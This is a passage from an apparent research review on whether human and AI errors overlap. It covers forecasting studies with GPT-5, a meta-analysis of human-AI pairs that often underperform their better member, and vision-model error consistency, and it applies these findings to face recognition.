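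Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, OpenAI models from 2025. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts. The correlation was 0.216 on 43 social science survey experiments, where the task was to predict the size of each effect.

The 0.963 correlation may reflect the events more than the forecasters. Suppose half of a set of events will happen, nobody can foresee which, and two forecasters give probabilities that scatter independently around 50%, typically by 10 points. If error is the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), their errors have a correlation of 0.96 because both include the same outcome. With the outcome held fixed, as in Byun and Wilder's theory, the errors are uncorrelated. The people's average squared error of 0.514 is also strangely high,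 since answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25. The 0.963 is therefore weak evidence that people and the model reason alike.

The lack of gain doesn't depend on that correlation. After the researchers adjusted the human forecasts to fit the outcomes as well as possible, the average squared error was 0.154, and adding the model's forecasts left it at 0.154. Their combination rule is cautious by design, so a rule fitted to many past outcomes might produce a larger gain. On the survey experiments, the adjusted human error was 0.00524, and the combination reduced it by about 3%.

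They also tried to make the model err differently by changing its instructions. One prompt asked it to predict and correct human errors. Others asked it to depart from its own first line of reasoning or from the reasons people had given, and another limited the information it could use. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative. The prompt to correct human errors raised it to 0.995 on ForecastBench.

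The one success came from asking for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments, which moved the correlation from 0.216 to −0.338. The model's average squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but because its errors differed more from the human ones, the combined forecast improved, cutting the adjusted human error by 6.5%. Byun and Wilder conclude that developers may have to train models to complement people, since instructions alone rarely achieve this.

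### When pairs beat their better member

These examples cover only a few tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis cited earlier, covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the machine (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

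The pair beat both the person and the machine when people were more accurate than the machine (g = 0.46), but did worse than the machine when the machine was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface on different tasks, with an AI system that was 73% accurate on each.

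| Task | People alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the errors were independent, the pair settled about 86% of its disagreements correctly on birds and needed 61% to match its better member. On reviews, it settled about 60% correctly and needed 69%. These results fit the suggestion, but they could also reflect errors overlapping by different amounts in the two tasks.

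Another, simpler explanation is that the person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. People who tend to stick with their own answer, as volunteers did in the face experiments, lose much more accuracy when the machine is the better judge than when they are. Modern face software is more accurate than most people on clear photographs, so face comparison is among the cases where a person and a machine together usually do worse than the machine alone.

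The type of task also mattered. On decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options, pairs did worse than the better of the person or machine alone (g = −0.27). On tasks such as writing or making images, pairs appeared to do better, but that result could have been due to chance (g = 0.19). Showing the machine's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the machine in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

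Part of the average loss may come from how researchers make the comparison. They compare the pair with whichever member scored higher, and luck tends to inflate the higher of two measured scores, so a pair that truly equalled its better member would look slightly worse. This bias is unlikely to explain a loss as large as 0.54.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments in the meta-analysis gave people little chance to learn when to trust the machine. They re-examined all 74 papers. The typical study had 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with feedback.

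Pairs with feedback did somewhat better relative to their better member (g = 0.12) than pairs without it (g = −0.17), although neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider among experiments that also explained the machine's answers, where g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. The 0.30 comes from 24 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge.

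If they are right, border control is a poor setting for a human-machine team, because an officer who lets an impostor through seldom finds out. Test cases with known answers could give officers the missing feedback.

Newer experiments haven't reversed the overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to the 2024 meta-analysis, finds that pairs still do better than people alone (g = 0.53 over 1,955 comparisons) but worse than the better member alone (g = −0.35 over 171). The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap. Fewer than one comparison in ten included the machine working alone, so most of this research cannot show whether the person improved on the machine.

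### Whether overlap grows as models improve

A more accurate program's errors could overlap with people's errors more or less than its predecessor's did. If the program stops making errors that people easily avoid, its remaining errors will be on dark photographs and unpredictable outcomes, which people also get wrong. But if it became more accurate by using cues that people ignore, its remaining errors could differ from theirs.

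In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested how well 58 vision models and 19 people recognised objects in pictures with unusual distortions, such as tiles that turn the picture into a mosaic or stickers that cover parts of it. The best models matched or beat the best person. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

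Kappa can stay the same while overlap grows, however, because its maximum falls as the gap in accuracy widens. If a person and a model are each right 75% of the time, a kappa of 0.27 means the person is right on about 55% of the cases the model gets wrong. If the model improves to 95% and kappa stays at 0.27, this coverage falls to zero, because 0.27 is then the highest possible kappa. An institution choosing between versions of a program should therefore compare coverage.

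The newest models may also be starting to err more like people. *More Accurate, Less Human* tested 45 models on recognising objects from silhouettes, and 34 were more accurate than people. Of these, 30 made errors that were less consistent with people's than people's were with one another's, typically reaching 78% of the human level. The other four, all commercial models, matched the human level. Across all 45 models, accuracy correlated only weakly with how human-like the errors were (a rank correlation of 0.38). The test had 80 images, so a few pictures could change which models reach the human level.

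Xu, Dickens and colleagues found no model that agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other, but they tested older types of model. On mildly distorted pictures, convolutional networks (an older design) made errors more like people's than vision transformers (a newer one) did, while on badly distorted pictures the reverse was true. Models that also learn from text were among the most human-like at both levels of distortion. Replacing one kind of network with another could therefore increase the overlap with human errors on some images and reduce it on others.

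These studies show that accuracy can rise without errors becoming much more human-like. The findings are weak evidence about face recognition, because naming an object is a different task from deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Some face recognition programs also ignore differences that people would find decisive, such as apparent sex.

The closest evidence from faces comes from changing the threshold. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers missed a larger share of the false positives that remained at a strict setting. If better software similarly leaves only the closest look-alikes, people will catch a smaller share of its false positives. No comparable evidence indicates whether they would catch more or fewer of its false negatives. A direct test would run successive versions of one program on the same photographs and have people judge every pair that each version got wrong,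 mixed with pairs it got right. Comparing the share of each version's errors that people caught, separately for false positives and false negatives, would show whether the person is still a useful second judge.
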